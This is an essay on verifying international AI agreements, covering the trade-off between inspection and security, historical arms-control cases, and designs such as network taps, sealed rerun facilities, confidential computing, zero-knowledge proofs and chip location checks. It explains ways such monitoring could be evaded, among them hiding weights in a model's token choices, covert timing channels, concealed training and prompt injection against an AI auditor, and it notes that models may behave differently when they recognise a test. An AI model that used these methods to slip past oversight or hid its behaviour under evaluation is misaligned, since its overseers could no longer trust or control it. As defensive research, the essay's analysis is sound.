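δ[λ + (1 − λ)τ]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that A detects an attempt in a given period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and k is the cost of the attempt. S is the largest reward A can offer for compliance, and G is how much better off B would be with its new arms than under A's punishment. The discount factor δ is below 1 because both states value the future less than the present. Closer monitoring raises τ and makes this condition easier to meet.

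The second requirement is security:

1 + δW + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W is what A would get from a conflict it started while B was open to inspection. N is what B would get from a conflict after arming, and C is what B would get without a deal if it tried to arm and failed. The right-hand side is the total value the two states have to divide, counting each period as worth 1. The left-hand side adds the current period to what each state could get by abandoning the deal, A by attacking and B by expelling the inspectors and arming. If the sum exceeds the total, no division will keep both states in the deal. Closer monitoring tends to raise W, which makes the sum more likely to exceed the total.

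An example with invented numbers shows how the requirements can conflict. Suppose δ is 0.9, so the total is 10. Arming costs B 0.1 per period and has a one-in-ten chance of success. In a conflict, B would get 7 if newly armed and 3 if not, while A would get 5 against an unarmed rival it had not inspected. S, the expected cost of the arming that a deal would save, is then about 0.53, and G is 4. A needs about a 50 per cent chance of detecting an attempt in each period, and B can tolerate inspections as long as they do not raise A's conflict payoff from 5 to more than about 6.7. If inspections that catch half of all attempts raise it only to 5.5, the two can make a deal. If the first visit to B's bases would raise it to 7, no design of inspections would make a deal possible. If A's satellites already catch half of all attempts, the two can make a deal without inspections.

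In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if inspectors learn nothing of military use, however tempting it is to cheat. They add in the appendix to their article that when there is no deal, B stays closed even though A already knows that B will try to arm. B does this to protect its prospects in a conflict, not to hide its plan to arm. A government that refuses inspection is therefore not necessarily cheating.

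Two of the model's simplifications matter for AI. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring never produces a false alarm, and they note that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because A would punish B even when B complied. Inspectors of AI models raise false alarms, as when Taylor and colleagues' auditors suspected all three honest models. Coe and Vaynman also assume that B knows whether it is complying, but the developer of an AI system may not know this.

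### Iraq after the Gulf War

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq, mainly through UNSCOM, to verify that the country had given up its weapons of mass destruction. The United States could not have verified this from outside. Iraq had hidden how advanced its nuclear programme was before the war, and for years afterwards it hid parts of that programme and most of its work on biological weapons. Coe and Vaynman note that this hidden work came to light only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Iraq also kept its weapons experts, so it could have restarted its programmes quickly.

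Meanwhile the United States was trying to help Saddam's domestic opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that for three years American agencies had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in the UN teams, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to listen to the Iraqi military.

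The places inspectors most needed to see were also the ones where Saddam was most vulnerable. His palaces were large enough to hide serious weapons work, but he lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. Anyone who inspected the palaces and interviewed the office's staff would learn a good deal about how to get past his bodyguards. On audiotapes captured later, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to such sites.

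Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide, although some intelligence analysts suggested that the regime might be worried about its safety. The obstruction was weak evidence of hidden weapons, with a likelihood ratio close to 1 in the terms used earlier for probes, because a frightened regime would have kept inspectors out of the palaces whether or not it had weapons there.

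Many accounts say instead that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. Koblentz found no evidence for this and much evidence against it. But Coe and Vaynman go too far when they conclude that the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war without the trade-off. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and entered presidential palaces, but the United States still invaded four months later. The case is much better evidence of why Iraq obstructed inspections than of why the war happened.

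The inspections in Iraq are also a harder case than the NSA's break-in to the five Chinese computers, because Saddam was right that the inspections were helping his enemies.

### The interwar powers and the Cold War

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships by treaty but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so governments could rely on spies and newspapers to reveal a violation. The Washington and London naval treaties did not provide for inspections. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked limits on aircraft, as Allied inspectors had done in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles.

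Britain would not accept inspections of its own forces, because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it depended on its friends and enemies not knowing. Under the Treaty of Locarno, France was counting on British help against a German attack, and inspectors might have shown the French how little help Britain could give. A government whose AI programme was weaker than its allies believed would have the same reason to refuse inspections.

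During the Cold War, both superpowers recognised the trade-off early. A 1951 CIA report recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though it considered them the only way to be sure of Soviet compliance. Most of the agreements the two sides reached covered weapons that each could count from space. The main exception was the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. Their mobile launchers could move at night and evade satellites, so the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have visited the factories where the United States was developing stealth technology.

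The two sides solved the problem by narrowing what inspectors could see. American negotiators proposed access to only one missile factory, and devised a sensor that would show whether each missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Everyone understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders dropped their opposition after deciding that their generals had been resisting inspections mainly to conceal waste and incompetence. An AI company that cites security to keep inspectors out may also be trying to avoid embarrassment.

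Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. This figure measures the size of those races, not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. The internal documents are more persuasive, because British and American officials privately raised the same worry decades apart and about very different weapons.

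### Dual use and integration

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make the trade-off severe. They use "distinguishability" differently from Jervis, to mean how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. When the two look alike, inspectors have to examine them more closely. Their second variable is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more integrated it is, the more unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to see. They apply both variables to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves.

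| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions look different | Few obstacles to agreement. Example: long-range missiles since about 1970. | Close inspection would be risky, but states can mostly do without it. Examples: warships, aircraft. |
| Military and civilian versions look alike | States need close inspection and can usually tolerate it. Example: nuclear technology. | The "dead zone", where states need close inspection but cannot tolerate it. Examples: cyber weapons, drones, satellites since the 1970s. |

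Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. States accepted this in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because inspecting a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they did not mention any wider military risk.

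Weapons for attacking satellites fell into the dead zone. By the 1970s, the same kind of spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or to sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but could not find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might settle such questions in principle but would expose too much about American military and civilian space systems. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

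Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone as well. They expect military and civilian AI systems to look the same unless an inspector has access to their inner workings. They also expect armed forces and companies to use AI so widely that even a limited disclosure could reveal information about other weapons or products. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face insurmountable challenges, and recommend that states agree on how they may use it instead of what they may build. They admit that a violation of such an agreement would be discovered only after the damage was done. This would do little to reassure a government that feared losing control of a superintelligent system.

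Their conclusion about AI goes beyond their evidence. Their study excludes technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity, yet they describe AI as an enabling technology. They also treat AI as a single technology, but a treaty could cover just part of it. A large data centre is much easier to distinguish from other buildings than a military model is from a civilian one.

### How severe the trade-off is for AI

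Lamberth and Scharre also cite the trade-off in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, but they are less pessimistic. They think a total ban on military AI is unworkable, but that states might ban particular uses and verify compliance through intrusive inspections, weapon features visible from outside, or restrictions on computing hardware.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) tests the hardware option on an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing, and a joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with inventories of chips. Daley places large data centres between missile silos, which are easy to see and count, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Data centres are big industrial installations, but one cluster of chips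 may do commercial, intelligence and military work. A monitor checking whether a training run had stayed under the limit could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

Daley argues that better technology can make matters worse, even though many people hope it will let inspectors learn more while intruding less. The analysis that detects a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from innocent data. For example, a series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The inspected country also has to consider what its rival might infer from the same records years later with better AI. If these risks lead it to hand over less, the rival becomes less certain and asks for more, which makes the inspected country more afraid of spying.

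In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis raises both the chance of detection and the inspecting side's prospects in a conflict, and whether a deal becomes easier depends on which rises faster. Daley gives no evidence about which does. The 1987 missile treaty is an encouraging precedent, because its factory sensor improved detection and revealed very little else. Daley asks for a similar property, which he calls filterability, in AI inspections. The channel that gives inspectors evidence should separate it from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. He presents it as a conjecture that this could work for AI against a hostile state.

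There is also no technical answer to how much monitoring is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from seismologists. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley expects similar disputes over AI, in which opponents of an agreement can present any imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement could not be verified.

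These writers disagree partly because they have different agreements in mind. Daley's agreement would cover only computing power and would only give warning, so its inspectors would never need to look inside a model. The treaty-grade assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* is a far higher standard. The trade-off is worst when inspectors want to know what a model aims at, because they then need the same weights and training data that an attacker wants.

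### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Nuclear scientists have worked for decades on an extreme version of this problem. Under a treaty that limited warheads, an inspector would have to confirm that a sealed container held a real warhead. Measuring the object's radiation would confirm this but would also reveal secrets of its design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device or procedure that gives the inspector a yes-or-no answer and withholds the data behind it. A detector and a small computer sit inside a closed box, and the inspector sees only a green or red light.

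The two sides then have to agree on whose box to use. If the inspector supplies it, the host will fear that it secretly stores or transmits the measurements. If the host supplies it, the inspector will fear that it always shows green, or does so whenever the host gives a hidden signal. They can build several identical boxes together and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take home and dismantle. But the host will not let the inspector take away a box that has measured a warhead, because it might still contain secret data, so the inspector can never examine the box that was used. Each side would also like to be the last to handle that box before the measurement. Britain and Norway began working together on these problems in 2007 and built such a device.

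In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that avoids much of this difficulty. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their version compares an object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, using a beam of neutrons and an array of detectors behind the object. The number of neutrons that reach each detector depends on the materials in the way, so the raw counts would form an image of the warhead's secret design.

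To hide the image, the host loads each detector with a count beforehand. If the two sides agree on a total of 1,000, the host loads 700 where a real warhead would let 300 neutrons through, and 550 where it would let 450 through. After a real warhead has been in the beam, every detector reads about 1,000, and the inspector learns only that the object matches. A fake that lets through different numbers of neutrons produces readings that are too high or too low.

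The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host prepares one set of detectors for the reference warhead and another for the object being inspected, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which. A set loaded for the fake then has an even chance of being placed behind the real warhead, where it gives the wrong readings. After five rounds, a cheating host would have about a 3 per cent chance of escaping detection. The detectors can also work without electronics, using droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, so they contain no software in which either side could hide anything.

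Glaser and his colleagues tested the method in simulations, and a Princeton team that included Glaser and Goldston later demonstrated it on metal cubes. The method protects the host's secrets only if the host is honest, because a mismatch reveals part of the hidden image. It also requires a genuine reference warhead. An inspector might get one by choosing a missile at random from those on duty, since a country is unlikely to arm its own missiles with fakes.

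Much of this depends on features that an AI model lacks. The protocol tests only whether two objects match. A government examining a rival's new model wants to know what the model can do or what it aims at, and has no reference model that both sides know to be safe. A warhead's materials and shape largely determine what it is, and the neutrons measure both. No comparable measurement of a model's weights would rule out a backdoor. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which a warhead cannot do.

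Unlike a warhead, an AI model can be duplicated by copying a file. A country that dismantles a warhead in front of inspectors has one fewer, but a developer that deletes a model in front of them may have another copy elsewhere. A tool for examining a model also has to be software running on a computer, so the two sides must again decide whose device to trust, and droplets cannot solve that problem here. Matching is still useful in AI, because a digital fingerprint can show that a file is the one its owner declared. Some technical designs try to make other questions about AI equally narrow.

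### Evaluators who are not rivals

Inspection is much easier when the inspector has no reason to attack. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian report (2026), six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the researchers as colleagues, and compared the researchers to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can demand redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

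The trade-off between transparency and security remains even with independent evaluators. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and publish only their conclusions, which makes them a kind of human information barrier. But their access can also expose weaknesses. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could fix these, but a foreign government that found them might have used them to break in.

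OpenAI was more cautious. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but the agreements it announced on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce were narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected safety tests and many transcripts of earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. OpenAI can also ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

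Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If they are approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, they must inform the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but said the programme did not meet Altman's promise.

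All these arrangements rest on contracts and goodwill. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has and some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. This is a serious objection to METR as a regulator, but those close ties also help to explain why Anthropic lets METR see so much. A company can choose evaluators it trusts, vet them, and take them to court if they break their contracts, but it could do none of this with inspectors from a hostile government.

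Coe and Vaynman consider whether a third party could inspect on behalf of two rivals and tell them only whether each was complying. In principle this would remove the trade-off. But both rivals would have to believe that the third party was impartial and could keep spies out of its own ranks, which is hard to expect after UNSCOM. Beijing would be unlikely to regard an American nonprofit as impartial. An evaluator that works with several developers also becomes a valuable target for spies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so a spy who got into METR might learn about all four companies.

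## Technical designs for checking a rival's AI without being able to alter it

Two rivals that cannot agree on an impartial inspector might instead agree on equipment that discloses only a few facts. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft that the engineer Naci Cankaya posted to invite corrections, describes one such design in full. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the host that owns the machines and the inspector who checks them are hostile governments with the best hackers in the world. The host wants to run forbidden work unnoticed, and the inspector wants to steal the host's weights, code and data.

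### From the network tap to the verdict

The inspector first puts a network tap, a device that copies traffic, on every cable between the AI chips and the outside world, because a data centre's results are of little use to its owner until they leave the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes the device in detail. When a customer sends a question to a chatbot, the data centre decrypts the question and passes it through the tap on the way to the chips. The answer passes through the tap on the way out. The tap computes a hash of each batch of data without interpreting it.

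A hash is a short string of characters calculated from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from a hash to the data or find different data with the same hash. The inspector receives the hashes while the host keeps the traffic. This commits the host to its records, because an altered record would no longer match its hash. The host also writes a manifest stating what each stretch of traffic contained, such as an answer to a customer or a file download.

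The inspector's tap sits in the host's building and might send the inspector more than hashes. An optical splitter, made by fusing two strands of glass fibre, therefore gives the host an exact copy of everything the tap sends. The host recomputes the hashes from its own records and checks whether anything else went out with them. The tap could still signal through tiny variations in timing or light, so a device belonging to the host receives the hashes and resends them on a fixed schedule. A second splitter lets the inspector confirm that the host did not change them. Nuclear scientists struggled to settle whose equipment to trust. This design addresses that problem by having each side use its own electronics and monitor the other's. The only parts both must trust are the glass splitters, which they can examine under a microscope.

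The host might also try to smuggle messages past the tap in parts of the traffic that the hashes do not cover, such as spare fields in packet headers. A device called an active warden overwrites these fields with random numbers and evens out the gaps between packets. If either side chose the random numbers, it could use them as a code, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the warden combines the two.

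The inspector later picks records at random and challenges the host to produce them. If a share *f* of the records are false and the inspector checks *n* of them, the probability of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a fraction *f* of the host's records are false, the host escapes detection only if all *n* sampled records are true, which happens with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. When 1 per cent of records are false, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, whether there are a million records or a billion.

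| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

These figures assume that the inspector recognises every false record in the sample. If the inspector recognises only half of them, sampling 300 records gives a 78 per cent chance of detecting cheating when 1 per cent of all records are false.

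The host takes the chosen records into a sealed facility inside its own data centre. The facility may be no bigger than three server racks and has no connection to the working machines. It contains at least three small clusters of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each cluster checks that the records match their hashes, then reruns the computation to see whether the declared model produces the same output from the same input. The inspector may not trust the fast AI chips needed for this, so a simpler computer that the inspector does trust gives them the input but withholds the output the host claimed, which means the chips can match that output only by running the computation.

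Exact reruns are difficult because computers round off after each addition, so the same numbers added in a different order can give a slightly different total. Cankaya argues that a rerun can be exact if the host logs a few details, including the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip was handling at once. A commenter on the draft objected that a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software would prevent exact reruns, and that the burden would drive serious work onto unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that the main programs for running finished models already give identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for running finished models but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones.

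If the three clusters agree, a short message leaves the facility and both sides get a copy. The message only needs to list the hashes that passed or identify the suspicious ones. If the clusters disagree, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate. A device could be rigged to disagree in order to send its owner one bit of information, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how many such disagreements to tolerate.

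### What gets past the tap

In theory, this design has the property Daley asked for, because the host can see everything the inspector collects. The inspector never holds the weights and has no route from the sealed facility back to the working model. The inspector could still estimate how busy the data centre was from the number of hashes, unless the host padded its traffic.

But some of the equipment can alter traffic as well as read it. A splitter only divides light, whereas the active warden sits in the path of all the traffic and rewrites part of it, so anyone who made it fail would cut the data centre off from the outside world. Both sides can check how the warden alters each packet, which would let them detect the sabotage but not prevent it.

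The host's best way to cheat is to hide data in the model's answers. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and a rerun that tolerates small numerical differences leaves the host some freedom to choose tokens that encode that data. Cankaya and colleagues put this freedom at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully occupied and the host controls every answer. Exact reruns would nearly eliminate this freedom, which is why the argument about rounding matters.

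Sampling has a different weakness, which is that it can miss small violations. Cankaya describes a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. Even if an inspector shows that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the records are false, there could still be almost 17 million false ones. Sampling at this level would expose a large, continuing violation, but a host that needed only a few hundred forbidden answers would almost certainly escape. Cankaya relies on deterrence, reasoning that cheating is not worthwhile if the probability of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. But a government that expected a secret project to settle its rivalry permanently might value the gain above any penalty.

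The tap also does not stop a host from doing secret work inside the monitored cluster, though it makes the results hard to remove. Measuring electricity could help detect such work, since chips running it would draw more power than their declared work required. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip for this purpose, including some taken while training was hidden in what looked like ordinary service to users. Unlike the meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated for a whole facility, this method measures the current going into a chip, so the inspector needs to be much closer to the machines.

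Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion. They expect dedicated hardware to make up the difference, and other engineers have built wardens that work at that speed, though none designed for use between two hostile governments. The engineering firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot with taps and recomputation on one rack of H200s. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such mechanisms and publishes the results, including the failures. Both companies stand to gain if the field grows, but a test in which the attackers control the plan is the right kind of evidence to look for.

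### Protected areas in chips

Confidential computing is simpler because the chip itself does the checking. The chip encrypts a program and its data so that even the machine's owner cannot read them, and it uses a secret key that the manufacturer installed to sign a statement of which program is running. An inspector who trusts the key knows which code ran and on what data. Both sides can read the program beforehand, and if the hardware is sound, only the program's output leaks.

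Recent Nvidia chips already include the technology, which makes it the most mature option. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran code they had all inspected on data they kept secret from one another. Harack points out that inspectors may have secrets too. A test of whether a model understands biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that sees the test in advance can train its model to pass.

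Harack considers confidential computing good enough for most commercial purposes but would not rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China. Manufacturers designed it to protect customers from ordinary attackers. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's keys could forge the signed statements, and anyone who corrupted the chip's design could read or change the weights while the owner believed they were protected. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can weaken a chip during manufacture by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon. This adds no circuits, and inspectors would struggle to find it even with an electron microscope. A software update cannot repair the flaw.

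For the most sensitive cases, Harack proposes combining hashes with a neutral data centre that both sides guard, where the host would bring its records for checking. Cankaya prefers a sealed facility in each of the host's own buildings, so that secret data never leave the building. One shared site is easier to guard than dozens of small ones, but a breach there would expose the secrets of everyone who had used it.

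### Zero-knowledge proofs

In a zero-knowledge proof, the host publishes a hash of its model's weights and then proves mathematically that a model with those weights produced a given output from a given input. This requires no trusted chip or sealed facility. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

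Proving that a language model's computation was done correctly takes far longer than the computation itself. Cankaya's overview reports that zkLLM, a proof system built for language models, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. The same chip can run that pass in under a second. The inspector can reduce the burden by checking only a sample of the work. A hundred such chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, and if all of them passed, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's work broke the rules. Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much computation for a model 100 times larger, but this estimate is extrapolated from much smaller models.

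Existing zero-knowledge proof systems usually reveal the model's architecture, such as how many layers it has. They also work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the proof may cover a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed. But zero-knowledge proofs give the inspector the least opportunity to tamper, because none of the inspector's devices touch the host's data. Their main limitation is that they prove only what the host chooses to submit, so an inspector would still need taps to know whether the host had left anything out.

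### Custody of the weights and checks of memory

Another design keeps the weights in a tamper-resistant module that accepts inputs and returns outputs but never releases the weights. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in AI and security what the field most needs. They ranked such a module eighth in importance, four places below confidential computing. The module would mainly protect against theft, but if both sides trusted it, it could also certify which model produced an answer.

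The module could not prove that the host had no other copy of the weights from before they were loaded into it. Keeping the model in the module is also risky, because anyone able to update the module could replace the model, and locking the module would cut off the owner's access. As of 2026 the module is a research priority rather than a product, so there is little evidence of how well it would resist an attack by a government.

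Inspectors may also want to check that a machine is not holding a second, undeclared model. One method is to fill all of its memory with random numbers, then request a few of them and time the reply. A machine that had kept some space for something else would have to fetch the missing numbers from elsewhere. Reading from its own memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching from another machine takes at least ten times as long. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their storage drives would take hours. Nobody has yet shown that an inspector can measure the timing difference reliably over a data centre's network. The method also requires the host to let the inspector overwrite whatever its machines were holding, which makes it the furthest of all the checks from read-only access.

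### An AI inspector that is erased

The host can delete an AI inspector as soon as it has given its answer, whereas a human inspector would remember the host's secrets. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a version of this idea. One AI agent asks a question for the inspecting side, and another gives access to the host's files. An AI auditor running in a protected area of a chip reads the files and answers true, false, unsure or error. Both sides can read the auditor's code beforehand, and the auditor keeps no memory of the case afterwards.

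An answer chosen from four possibilities carries at most two bits, so 1,000 answers carry no more than 2,000 bits, about as much as 250 characters of text. But the host would also need a say in what the inspector asks, because even a few bits can reveal something sensitive. An inspector who may ask whether a quantity is above or below a chosen value can find one number among 1,000 possibilities with ten questions, and might use them to learn the size of a training run or the number of layers in a model.

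The protocol shows what answer a given program gave about a given set of files. The answer could still be wrong, because it depends on the auditor's judgement and the files may contain text written to mislead the auditor (prompt injection). Erasure also makes errors harder to investigate. The host keeps a private log of the messages, which leaves the host only when strictly necessary, so an inspector who doubts a verdict may have little to examine.

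The auditor does not need to change the host's files, and cannot do so if the protected area works. The protocol therefore depends on the same hardware that Harack would not trust against a great power. Cankaya suggests running similar software in the sealed facility instead, where it would check things a rerun cannot, such as whether an answer helped someone commit fraud. A commenter objected that false alarms would undermine this. If the auditor wrongly flags one honest record in 1,000, a sample of 300 records from an honest host will contain at least one false alarm about 26 per cent of the time. A cheating host could wait until the inspector had learned to ignore the alarms.

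### How the surveys differ

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 expert interviews and grouped the options for verification into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and together they would make up for one another's failures. But Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get round the technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

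Baker and colleagues include cyber espionage in the sixth layer, national intelligence, so a state that used all six layers would keep probing its rival's networks while the two inspected each other by consent. Verification may therefore not end the cybersecurity dilemma. Baker and colleagues recognise that espionage is more adversarial than the alternatives. Using all six layers might still be an improvement, because a government that learned most of what it wanted from inspections would have less reason to break in.

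Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies more on access. Many of the ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, but the paper argues that states can often make up for this by letting inspectors into data centres. That would allow an agreement sooner, but it would involve the exposure that has led states to refuse inspections before. The paper also examines limiting the speed of connections between chips, which would permit inference but make large training runs impractical. The inspector would need to read hardly anything under such a limit, but someone would gain control over how the host's machines can work together.

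The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is the most optimistic survey. It concludes that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Harack's article builds on this survey. Baker and colleagues would probably agree that such verification is possible, but they put more emphasis on the research that has to succeed first. Judging by the 2026 pilots, engineers have begun this work but are far from finishing it.

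In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) divide the field into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They treat these as complementary and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Their conclusions are cautious, but the paper is notable because Chinese researchers wrote it with colleagues from other countries. They also ask how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. This is as important as the designs themselves, because even if American engineers alone developed a perfect tap, Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to install it.

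### The H20 dispute

A dispute over Nvidia's chips shows how equipment for checking can itself look like a threat. In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, so that officials could detect smuggling to China. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. A backdoor in a chip is a hidden way to spy on it or control it remotely, rather than a behaviour that a model has learned. The regulator referred to the American calls for tracking but published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches.

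Nvidia's denial was weak evidence, because the company would have denied the allegation either way. Chinese engineers could take an H20 apart, but no examination would have ruled out a flaw planted during manufacture. The allegation may also have been a bargaining move, or a way to steer Chinese companies towards domestic chips. By January 2026, China had allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Washington Examiner. This suggests that Beijing either did not believe American chips were dangerous or thought the risk acceptable for commercial work.

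The location check at the centre of the dispute is fairly harmless in itself. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot speed it up. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise for *Should We Track AI Chips?* He is one of three researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who compared ways to locate chips. They found that only timed signals and physical inspections met their standards, which included accuracy and security. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals.

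A chip's reply to a timed signal reveals its location but does not let anyone alter the chip. But the chip needs a secret key, software that replies and an outside connection, and its owner has to trust that the software does nothing else. Other proposals go further. Koopmanschap and Barten list one for offline licensing, in which a chip's built-in software would enforce export controls. A chip that stops working when its licence runs out has a kill switch. Baker and colleagues advise caution about any verification mechanism that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

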